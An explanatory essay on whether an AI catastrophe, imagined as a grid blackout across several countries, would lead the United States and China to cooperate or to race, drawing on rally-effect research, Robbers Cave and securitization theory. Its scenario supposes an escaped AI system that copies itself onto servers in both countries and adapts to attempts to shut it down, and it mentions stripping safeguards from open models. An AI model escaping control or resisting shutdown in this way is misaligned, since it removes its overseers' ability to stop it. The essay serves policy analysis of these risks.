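# Whether an AI Catastrophe Would Unite Rival States or Set Off Blame and Faster Racing

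## The question and the possible outcomes

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system causes very large harm through an accident, misuse, loss of human control, or deliberate use by a state. None has happened so far. Suppose an AI system gets into the control software of electricity companies in several countries, including the United States and China, and shuts the grids down. Hospitals switch to generators, card payments stop, and for days nobody knows whose system it was. An American laboratory may have lost control of a system it was testing, a criminal group may have obtained a Chinese model, or a state may have built the system for this attack. What would Washington and Beijing do next?

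Some people who have thought about this expect the two governments to recognise a shared danger and cooperate against it. Others expect each government to suspect the other, take the blackout as proof of what AI can do as a weapon, and speed up its own program.

Many people who work on diplomacy and arms control hope for cooperation, as do AI safety advocates who favour international limits. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein sees a shared interest in averting disaster as the one thing that might bind the United States and China. He points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed everywhere but still found ways to contain the risk of nuclear war. The director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy draws the same parallel in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against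 AI catastrophe* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues that if a race carries some chance of killing everyone, Americans included, limits agreed with China may serve the United States better than winning. These writers mostly argue that the rivals *should* cooperate before anything goes wrong. The claim that a disaster would make them cooperate needs separate evidence. Goldstein concedes that controlling the technology competition "may be impossible to achieve".

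People who agree on little else expect an AI catastrophe to lead to blame and faster racing. Some are wary of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start there, because the Communist Party pushes AI development hard, has a record of mishandling crises and censors news of accidents. An American official who had absorbed that view would suspect China before the investigation began. Others see superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a weapon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls it the most powerful in history, and someone who believes that could well respond to a display of AI's destructive power by wanting more of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the whole world to stop building superintelligence, but they doubt that a disaster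 would bring this about. So how dangerous people think AI is does not determine whether they expect a catastrophe to unite rival states.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

CNAS defines a catastrophe by its size, as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that the state cannot manage at first. The cause matters at least as much as the size in predicting how a rival will react.

In an accident or a loss of control, nobody intends the harm. CNAS gives the examples of AI trading setting off a financial meltdown and an AI-enabled command system starting an exchange of weapons by mistake. In a loss of control, the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. These events probably offer the best chance of cooperation, since there is no enemy to punish and both countries run similar systems with similar faults. But the country where the event happened has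 to admit it, because an accident that a government hides looks to outsiders like negligence or an attack.

Misuse by a non-state group gives the two governments a common enemy. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this kind of misuse is the main danger. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that advanced AI is less likely to cause a great-power war than to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. But even a group with no ties to a state may use a model that is identified with one country. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports, they used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security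 Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, presents the breaches as an early warning about Chinese models. Yet anyone can download open-source software, so the tool's origin is weak evidence of who the attacker was.

In a theft or leak, someone gets a model out of the laboratory that made it, and the model causes harm in the new hands. Blame can then go to the thief or to the owner who failed to guard it. The United States and China already have a milder version of this dispute. Goldstein recounts that in February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. The aim in such cases is to train another model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The original model never leaves its owner's servers, but the chairmen of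 the two House committees still call the result "stolen intelligence". If a Chinese model trained this way caused a disaster, American politicians could blame China in the same terms.

If a state deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, that is an attack, and cooperation between attacker and victim is the least likely response, at least at first. The attack may also be hard to prove. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a missile strike on an AI facility would be obvious, while sabotage or a cyberattack could stay covert. Covert attacks weaken deterrence, because a state can't punish an attacker it can't identify.

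All four explanations fit the facts of the first few days of the blackout, so the two governments would have to start responding before they knew what kind of event it was.

### What the governments could do

"Unite" and "race" are rough labels. It helps to separate six outcomes:

- Joint control. The rivals place the most advanced AI development under common limits or common management. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, sketches one version: a network of national AI safety institutes, China's included, decides whether a model is safe, and governments enforce the decisions through their control of computing power.
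- Narrow risk-reduction agreements. The rivals cooperate on one danger or one procedure and leave the rest alone. The channel for AI-related incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), belongs here.
- Separate domestic tightening. Each state imposes stricter testing, security or licensing rules on its own developers, with no agreement between them. This takes no trust, but it has a cost that the treaty essay identifies: each government fears that regulating alone would hand the other an advantage.
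- Blame without a change of program. Governments trade accusations, perhaps sanctions, and development carries on as before.
- Faster racing. One or both states speed up.
- Sabotage or attack on a rival's program. A state tries to slow or destroy the other's AI development by cyberattack, covert action or open force.

Some proposals go further than a hotline but stop well short of joint control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI, because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look into each state's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

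Several outcomes can happen at once, and they already do. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week analysts were discussing new American restrictions on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to the détente, and the House committees published their report on Chinese models. A narrow agreement, a competitive move and an official accusation came within days of each other, without any catastrophe to prompt them. So if a modest agreement followed a disaster, the agreement might have come anyway.

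Joint control and faster racing exclude each other wherever the common limits apply, but other outcomes can occur together. A government can easily sign a safety agreement while funding a larger AI program, for example, so the question is which outcomes would dominate.

### Racing, the security dilemma and warning shots

Racing means giving up some safety to develop AI faster, in order to stay ahead of a rival or catch up. Faster progress from a better algorithm is not racing by itself. In his chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety and security. He thinks this is already visible in the commercial sector, and that as systems become more capable, the consequences grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures.

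Sarah Kreps disagrees about the source of the danger and worries most about a long, murky period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks with some autonomy. During that period, states would be guessing at each other's abilities and might miscalculate, so she argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Her argument depends heavily on transparency, and the editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure makes that less likely. A blackout of unknown origin, with each government hiding what its own laboratories had been doing, seems close to the worst case for transparency.

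The security dilemma is a large part of the usual explanation for why states would race even though racing is dangerous. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for leaving this concept out when he writes about China. AI seems especially prone to the problem, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in another country's grid.

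At the extreme, the dilemma leads to attack. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains why this could happen in a race towards decisive military technology. The winner may gain unassailable dominance and the loser may face annihilation, so a state that falls behind midway has a strong reason to strike while it still can. Both sides would therefore gain from calling the race off. Fearon's chapter partly answers this by arguing that AGI will neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the state that is behind has less to fear than this reasoning implies. But as Mueller points out, leaders' beliefs are what count, and leaders who had just watched an AI system black out several countries might not be reassured by Fearon's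 argument.

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger believable without itself being the worst case. Hopes for cooperation rest heavily on this idea, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that a superintelligence hostile to humanity would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to recover, so any disaster that people survive and learn from would come from a much weaker system. The public could easily draw some other lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the real problem was bad actors and that they must rush ahead to build better pandemic defences.

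They also cite COVID-19. Experts did not rule out a laboratory leak, and that possibility might have been expected to end the riskiest virus research, but by August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted around the world. Even readers who reject their premise about superintelligence can accept the more modest point that a disaster does not determine what lesson people draw from it. A government could see the blackout as a warning about runaway AI or about a rival's cyberweapons, depending partly on securitization, the process by which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and audiences accept it.

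Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning shot could still be useful, because a small AI disaster could lead politicians to ban superintelligence if people inside governments had prepared for it. They observe that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an opportunity. But officials who already want a crash program could use an AI disaster to start one.

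### The rivalry in late 2026

China trails the United States in AI by some months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data to December 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind last spring. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, says the gap is six to nine months and the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the gap in performance at only about 3 percent. These figures need not conflict, because strong models score similarly on easier tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of advanced science questions against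 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but an estimated 32% against 71% on difficult hacking problems.

In hacking, the House Homeland Security Committee no longer accepts that China is safely six months behind. Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer judged it comparable, at building complete cyberattack tools, to a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, which is still a five-month lag. The larger change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

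GCSP quotes Trump as saying he wants the United States to be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi's language is more cooperative, but his government is also competing. China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The two leaders left Shenzhen on warm terms, without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

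## Why a common threat might bring rivals together

The attacks of 11 September 2001 united Americans against a foreign enemy. Within days, most Americans of both parties backed a president whom only about half the country had supported the week before, and within a month the United States was at war. Uniting Washington and Beijing after an AI catastrophe would be different, because it would require cooperation between governments that were already opponents.

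The rally effect is a rise in support for a national leader within a country during an international crisis, whereas the common-threat effect is the tendency of rivals to cooperate when a danger threatens them both. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, treat conflict between groups as a game on two levels, because people can trust and cooperate with members of their own group or of the other one. A group whose members cooperate well with each other may be better at fighting its neighbours.

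### The rally effect

The political scientist John Mueller introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" to the study of public opinion in 1970. The largest rally on record followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Moore (2001), in *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect*, reported that George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% just before the attacks to 86% just after them. A week later Gallup measured 90%. The previous record was an 18-point rise at the start of the Gulf War in 1991. Presidential approval rose by 12 points after Pearl Harbor, when Franklin Roosevelt was already popular, and by 13 points in the Cuban missile crisis.

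Moore's table covers only rallies of ten points or more, so it can't show how often a crisis fails to produce one. *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) examines all 193 militarised disputes between the United States and other countries from 1933 to 1992. The average rally after a use of force was small and statistically insignificant. Rallies were larger when a full war began, when the New York Times gave the dispute a prominent headline, and when the White House spoke up and both parties backed it. Baker and Oneal conclude that the size of a rally depends mainly on how politicians and the press present the crisis. According to the review *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, only wars and spectacular events such as large terrorist attacks consistently produce big rallies. A blackout across several countries would be spectacular enough,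 though it might lack an obvious enemy like those of 1941 and 2001.

A threat can also unite citizens without increasing support for their leaders. Balcells, Tellez and Villamil (2023) found that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Spaniards identified more strongly with Spain, even in Catalonia and the Basque Country, but thought no better of their political leaders. In the United States, commentators have often predicted that a threatening China would bring Republicans and Democrats back together. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick tested that prediction in three ways.

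She first analyzed speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some point triggered a security crisis for the United States. She trained software to guess each speaker's party from the words used. If the parties talk alike, the software does no better than chance, so more accurate guesses indicate more division. In her simplest comparison, accuracy fell by about one percentage point during a crisis with the country being discussed. After she accounted for how divided Congress was overall at the time, the drop was smaller, and in one version it almost disappeared. She then compared the two parties' approval of the president in 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012. The gap narrowed during crises, but half of that effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later.

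Her last test was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. Four-fifths of them read a short report on the threat from China, including its ability to disrupt American electric grids by cyberattack, and the rest read nothing. Some reports attributed the warning to nonpartisan experts and others to the Trump administration. When the warning came from experts, the gap between the two parties' views of the threat was about a third as large as among people who read nothing. When it came from the Trump administration, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, so the gap was twice as large as among people who read nothing. Neither version made members of the two parties like each other noticeably more.

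Myrick studied unity between American political parties rather than between states. She found that reading about the Chinese threat increased support for using military force against China. If Americans united over an AI-caused blackout blamed on China, they would probably also be more likely to support military force against it.

A strong rally at home can work against unity abroad. A president with 86% approval has room to do almost anything, including make concessions, but he owes much of that approval to public anger at whoever caused the harm. An early deal with the suspected culprit would put that approval at risk. Xi Jinping could face similar pressure from Chinese nationalists, although nearly all the evidence on rallies comes from the United States. But Moore counts seven of his 16 big rallies as responses to the hope of peace. Dwight Eisenhower gained ten points from his Atoms for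 Peace speech in 1953, and Richard Nixon gained 16 from the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973. So a president who answered a catastrophe by proposing a joint investigation with China might also gain at home, as long as the public did not already blame China.

### The argument from a common threat

*Common-Enemy Effects*, by the economist Kris De Jaegher (2021), reviews a scattered literature on the idea that a common enemy, which can be a person, a group or nature itself, increases cooperation. Some economists explain the effect by arguing that danger makes each person's contribution more critical. Others model it as a coalition against a rival in a contest, or as a formal version of "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Experiments also support the idea. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describe studies in which people listened to several speakers and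 later tried to remember who had said what. Someone who confuses two Black speakers but never a Black speaker with a white one is probably sorting people by race. When the speakers talked about a common enemy, listeners made fewer mistakes of this kind. These studies found a change in how people perceive one another, which is still some distance from a change in what governments do.

Thomas Greminger, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argued in August 2026 that a shared perception of threat from AI may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He expects self-preservation to lead states to cooperate where formal regulation is out of reach. His precedents include cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. He also points out that states agreed on a UN cybercrime convention and an ocean conservation treaty in the previous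 two years, despite their divisions. For AI, he favours a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a global compact in which states would share definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together.

Nuclear proliferation is a closer precedent for AI than ozone depletion, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries while building thousands for themselves. No government competed to thin the ozone layer or thought that doing so would make it the world's leading power. Greminger sees signs that the United States and China are exploring something similar to the nuclear case, to keep the most powerful AI models away from malign actors. His argument is most convincing when the danger comes from a third party.

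Ronald Reagan liked to illustrate the common-threat argument with the extreme case of an alien attack. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled many years later that at their Geneva meeting in November 1985, Reagan asked him whether the Soviet Union would help if the United States came under attack from outer space. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same. The following month Reagan told an audience of American schoolchildren that an alien threat would make the two countries forget their differences.

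An alien invasion makes the conclusion look obvious because it grants everything the argument needs:

- Both sides see the danger.
- Both see it as coming from outside either of them.
- Acting together reduces it more than acting alone.
- Neither side expects to profit from the other's loss.

If investigators traced the AI system behind the blackout to an American laboratory that had lost control of it, how much of the argument would still hold?

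For a common threat to unite rivals, both sides need to see the danger. Chinese and American astronomers could each calculate the path of an approaching asteroid and would get the same answer. If an AI system escaped, much of the best evidence would be in one company's records. Chinese officials would have to rely on an American account of what the system was and whether it was still running, and American officials would have reasons to withhold some of it, since the same records would reveal how the model works. In Myrick's experiment, Democrats did not become more worried about China when the warning came from Trump, and officials in Beijing have stronger reasons than American Democrats to discount what he tells them. But they would not have to take his word for everything. The damage would be on their own territory, and Chinese laboratories build similar systems, so Chinese engineers could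 look for the same fault in their own. That would work for a fault that other laboratories can reproduce, but would help less with a freak event.

The claim that the danger comes from outside both sides is the hardest to defend for AI. Reagan's aliens belonged to neither country, but an American company built the escaped system, in a race that the American government wanted it to win. A Chinese official could reasonably see either negligence or a weapon that had escaped control. But rivals have united before against a danger that one of them had helped to create. In August 1939 Joseph Stalin signed a pact with Adolf Hitler, and the two then divided Poland. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain took Stalin's side anyway, because the German army now threatened both countries.

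On that precedent, an escaped system could become a common enemy if it were clearly beyond its makers' control and still doing harm in both countries. If it caused one burst of damage and then stopped, the two governments would have nothing left to fight together and would mostly discuss who was at fault.

An escaped AI arguably gives rival states more reason to act together than an asteroid would. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit without any Chinese help. An AI system that had copied itself onto servers in both the United States and China might survive unless both countries shut it down. However, each government might prefer to harden its own networks and build stronger AI defences, since hunting the system together would mean letting a rival see into its computers.

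Game theory gives this objection some support. In *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, De Jaegher (2017) used an evolutionary model and found that a worse danger increases cooperation when the defenders' efforts depend little on each other. When their efforts depend heavily on each other, a worse danger increases cooperation only if cooperating requires a large sacrifice, and discourages it if cooperating requires a small one. If the enemy also evolves, the common-enemy effect survives only where the efforts depend on each other least. An AI system that adapts to attempts to stop it looks like an evolving enemy, and states' efforts against it would depend heavily on each other, because shutting down the copies in one country would achieve little while others ran elsewhere. The model describes evolving populations rather than governments, so it is only a reason for caution.

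Other models also have mixed results. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, compare a natural threat with an intelligent attacker. The attacker's intelligence makes a difference if the defenders must publicly commit first, which exposes anyone who has not prepared, and if the attacker can't commit to striking at random. Whether this makes joint defence more likely depends on the parameters. Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), in *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, found that an enemy who attacks the links between players can lead them to build an efficient network or cause the network to fall apart.

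The remaining assumption is that neither side expects to profit from the other's loss. That would hold for a very large asteroid, because there would be no winner. Most disasters would hurt one side more than the other. If the blackout crippled American ports and laboratories for a month and China recovered in three days, some people in Beijing would see an opportunity. Trump's description of the AI race makes such thinking natural. GCSP quotes him as saying that whoever wins it "is probably going to win, period". One reply is that such gains can be an illusion, because a system that could not be stopped in America would not stay there, and the two economies are closely connected. Another is Fearon's argument that a lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival, which lowers the value of getting ahead. But both replies depend on leaders thinking more than a few months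 ahead, which they are least likely to do in a crisis.

### The Robbers Cave experiment

The most famous evidence that rivals can unite around a shared problem comes from a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif summarised the study in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, and Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) gave the full account in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*. The researchers brought about twenty boys, aged around 11 and 12, to Robbers Cave State Park. The boys came from similar, settled families and did not know each other. The researchers divided them into two groups, who became the Rattlers and the Eagles, and let each group form its own habits and leaders. Then they set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys traded insults, raided each other's cabins and fought,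 while solidarity inside each group rose, as in the rally effect but on a small scale. Sherif himself drew a comparison with the Cold War.

The researchers tried to end the hostility by bringing the groups together for pleasant activities. The boys ate in the same hall, watched films and let off firecrackers on the Fourth of July, but the hostility continued. They sat apart, jeered and threw mashed potatoes at each other.

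Sherif next gave both groups a problem that neither could solve alone, which he called a superordinate goal. The staff shut off the camp's water at the main tank and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap, then announced that about 25 people were needed to find the fault. Teams from each group searched different stretches of the pipeline and met at the tank, thirsty. Rattlers and Eagles took turns trying to clear the tap for over 45 minutes. When the water flowed, they celebrated together, and the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first. At supper that evening, the two groups threw food at each other again.

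One shared emergency brought a few hours of peace. The boys came to see each other differently only after a series of joint tasks, such as pooling money to hire a film and getting a food truck to run. By the end, 23% of the friends chosen by one group came from the other group, up from almost none. In the second group, the share was 36%. The share of harsh blanket judgements, such as calling all the others "sneaky", fell from 21% to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

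Before the water ran out, the camp's staff told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past. They did this to avoid being blamed, but it also gave both groups an outside culprit from the start. Nobody tested what would have happened if the Eagles had believed that the Rattlers blocked the tap. This matters because, in the case of the escaped AI, the Chinese government would believe roughly that its rival had caused the problem. Damn Interesting's *Not Your Average Summer Camp* also mentions critics who worry that the boys might have blamed each other and ended up more hostile than before if they had failed at their joint tasks.

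Sherif had also united rival groups at a 1949 camp by giving them a shared opponent. He dropped the method in 1954 because he thought uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. A shared problem such as a broken water supply does not carry that risk. The United States and China could unite against a criminal network or a runaway AI system without giving anyone else reason to feel threatened, but uniting against a third country that they held responsible would enlarge the conflict.

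Later critics have questioned the experiment itself. In *The view from the boys*, the writer Gina Perry (2014) interviewed former participants and staff and found that the adults had done much to stoke the conflict. They supplied matches for burning flags and manipulated scores to keep the contest close. In a study the year before, some of them pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the researchers were a third group, with their own aims and power over both sets of boys.

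Platow and Hunter (2014) explain in *Necessarily collectivistic* that the boys in the 1953 study had lived together and made friends before the researchers divided them. They then competed without much hostility, and even sabotage staged to look like the other side's work did not produce the conflict the researchers wanted. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) studied scouts who already knew each other well and found that solidarity within their small groups fell during camp, although Sherif's theory predicted a rise. So competition did not automatically produce hostility. Earlier friendship seems to have protected the boys in the 1953 study, and it may have made them slower to blame the other group when they found damage. Scientific and official contacts between the United States and China might offer a little of the same protection, although these governments have been rivals for years and are much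 closer to the Rattlers and Eagles after the tournament than to boys who had begun as friends.

Platow and Hunter still think the main lessons hold, and the criticisms weaken the account of how the conflict began more than the finding that joint tasks reduced it. The bigger difficulty is applying a finding about boys to governments. Adults at the camp chose the problem, made sure it could be solved and stopped the fights, but no one has that authority over the United States and China. Sherif's remarks on leaders carry over more easily. He observed that a leader who makes peace overtures during a conflict can lose standing with his own side, whereas a compelling shared goal gives him room to go further.

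### The alliance of 1941–45

The alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany is the strongest historical evidence that a common threat can unite hostile powers. Britain and the United States had sent troops to Russia during its civil war and saw communism as a menace, and Stalin expected the capitalist powers to turn on him eventually. Yet Winston Churchill promised help on the evening of the day Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Roosevelt extended American aid to the Soviets in the autumn of 1941, before the United States entered the war, and by 1945 the United States had sent them supplies worth about $11 billion.

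In 1941 it was not obvious that the United States would cooperate with the Soviet Union against Germany. That June, Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested helping whichever of the two was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible, though he added that he did not want Hitler to win. Roosevelt chose to help the Soviets because he judged that their defeat would leave Germany far stronger and more dangerous to America. The allies cooperated because they reached similar conclusions about who was the greater threat, not because they had come to trust each other.

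Even at its height the alliance was limited. The Americans and British built the atomic bomb together and hid it from their Soviet ally, while Soviet spies inside the project passed its secrets to Moscow. Similarly, if the United States and China were hunting a runaway AI system together, they could share information about it while keeping their most advanced models, and their plans for them, to themselves.

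The cooperation faded soon after the danger passed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and within days Truman, now president, ordered a sharp cut in supplies to the Soviet Union. In March 1947 he asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure, a policy that became known as the Truman Doctrine. His approval rating rose from 48% to 60%, and the gain lasted at least 36 weeks. Moore lists this among the rallies inspired by hopes of peace, and Truman did present the policy as a way to keep the peace, but the public was also rewarding him for standing up to a country that had been an American ally less than two years earlier.

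The wartime Allies wrote the United Nations Charter while they still needed each other, and the organisation outlasted their alliance, surviving the Cold War though it was often paralysed. Two governments shaken by an AI catastrophe might likewise create an institution that neither would agree to a year later. Speed would matter, because the sense of a common enemy would probably disappear once engineers had shut the system down.

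The danger would remain, since laboratories in both countries could produce another such system. But each government would then see the other's laboratories as part of the threat, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to see each other's nuclear weapons after 1945. The two superpowers eventually cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, though they took the most important early steps only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to one.

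## How an incident becomes a national security matter

The American and Chinese governments could treat the blackout as a technical fault, an attack or a danger to everyone, and their choice would depend on more than how much harm it did. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a coal power plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same country killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a likely response.

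Securitization is the process that makes the missile a question of survival and leaves the smoke as a question of pollution. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a book published in 1998. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to American writing about AI and break it into five parts:

- The securitizing actor presents the issue as a threat. This may be a president or a security agency, and sometimes it is a company or a group of scientists.
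- The referent object is the thing the actor wants to protect, usually the nation.
- The existential threat is the danger that, according to the actor, could destroy it.
- The audience consists of the people who can accept or reject the claim, such as a legislature, an army or the voters.
- The extraordinary measures are steps outside ordinary politics, for example action in secret or by emergency order.

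An attempt to present an incident as a national security threat succeeds only if its audience accepts it. Trump's warning in Myrick's experiment, for example, persuaded only part of its audience. An attempt can succeed even when the threat isn't real. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in nuclear missiles, and the United States built more of its own to catch up. By the early 1960s, as Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts, it was clear that the United States had been ahead.

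Officials can also describe a danger as a risk rather than a threat. A threat involves an enemy and an urgent need to set aside normal rules, while a risk could come from many sources, and the government's job is to watch for it and build in safety margins. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI for these differences. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20% of the coded passages and militarization for under 2%. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3% and militarization for 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

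Both documents dealt with the same technology, but a security commission's job is to look for adversaries. The two texts also come from different presidencies, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that they have too few documents to separate the effect of the institution from that of the president.

### One accident, two endings

In the earlier scenario, the blackout began when an American laboratory lost control of a system. Patients have died in both Chinese and American hospitals.

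In the first ending, China's security ministry speaks first, announcing that an American system has attacked the Chinese power grid. This presents the American AI program as a threat to the Chinese nation. The most important audience is the Communist Party leadership, which already believes that Washington wants to hold China back. Once the leadership accepts the claim, it can easily justify measures that would have looked extreme a week earlier, such as emergency money for Chinese laboratories, a purge of American software, and perhaps a cyber operation to find out what else the American laboratory has built. American officials detect the cyber operation and make the same kind of accusation against China, and by then neither government is talking about the fault that caused the blackout.

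In the second ending the facts are the same, but engineers from both countries are heard first, and they show that the fault also exists in Chinese systems. The two presidents describe AI that nobody can reliably control as a danger to humanity. If their governments accept this, they take exceptional measures together, such as halting the riskiest training and letting inspectors into each other's laboratories.

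Buzan and Wæver named this second kind of process macrosecuritization in 2009. In it, states come to treat their smaller security concerns as part of a single danger to much or all of the world. This is harder to achieve than the national kind. China's security ministry has to persuade only its own side, but Beijing and Washington have to accept, at about the same time, that humanity is threatened. Even a leader who believes the claim must ask whether the other leader believes it too or is only using it to slow a competitor down. And no government acts for humanity, so no ministry or budget is already in place to deal with a threat to it.

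Another explanation, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take up from Buzan and Wæver, is that nations and civilizations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does, perhaps because a nation can define itself against other nations. AI could be a partial exception, because people might see an escaped system that was still running as a common enemy.

A third possible outcome is no securitization. After a plane crash, investigators publish the cause and regulators change the rules, and few people see the crash as a threat to the nation's survival. Biden's order required the largest developers to report on their training and testing, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such duties are normal in aviation and pharmaceuticals. They think this kind of risk management leads to more lasting cooperation than the search for threats. Avoiding securitization seems a realistic hope after a small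 incident, but much less so after thousands of deaths, when voters would want someone to blame.

### How often the claim about humanity has won

The political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears studied why powerful states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole species. *Against Aschenbrenner* summarizes his work on ten attempts at macrosecuritization. The four that succeeded at least partly concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause). The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, global warming, the later idea of a climate emergency, a ban on nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and AI.

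Sears counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority called a danger existential for humanity and offered a way out, but states still did too little to remove it. In the failures, a story about national survival prevailed over one about human survival. The United States and the Soviet Union could both see that atomic bombs endangered everyone, but each was more afraid of facing the other without them. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, which compares three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. He traces the outcomes to the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups that push a security claim, and leaders' beliefs about threats. When these factors favour the national story, fear of "the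 Other" outweighs fear of the common danger.

Four out of ten is less discouraging than it may sound, but it is a poor estimate of the odds for AI. One scholar chose the cases, and several overlap, since two concern the climate and four concern nuclear weapons. Some verdicts are open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, Haydn Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. He also suggests that Sears overlooked a success, the superpowers' agreement to limit defences against missiles. And Sears finished his dissertation before AI became a major political issue, so he recorded AI as a failure when the contest over it had hardly begun.

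Arguments that a danger threatens all of humanity seem to have succeeded mostly when acting on them also served the national interest, as with nuclear proliferation and the ozone layer. The United States likewise gave up its biological weapons partly to keep them from spreading to its adversaries, and governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only afterwards. In Sears's clearest example of failure, atomic energy in 1946, the national interest conflicted with the argument about humanity. AI resembles atomic energy if leaders think mainly about the advantage of being first, and nuclear proliferation if they think mainly about terrorists.

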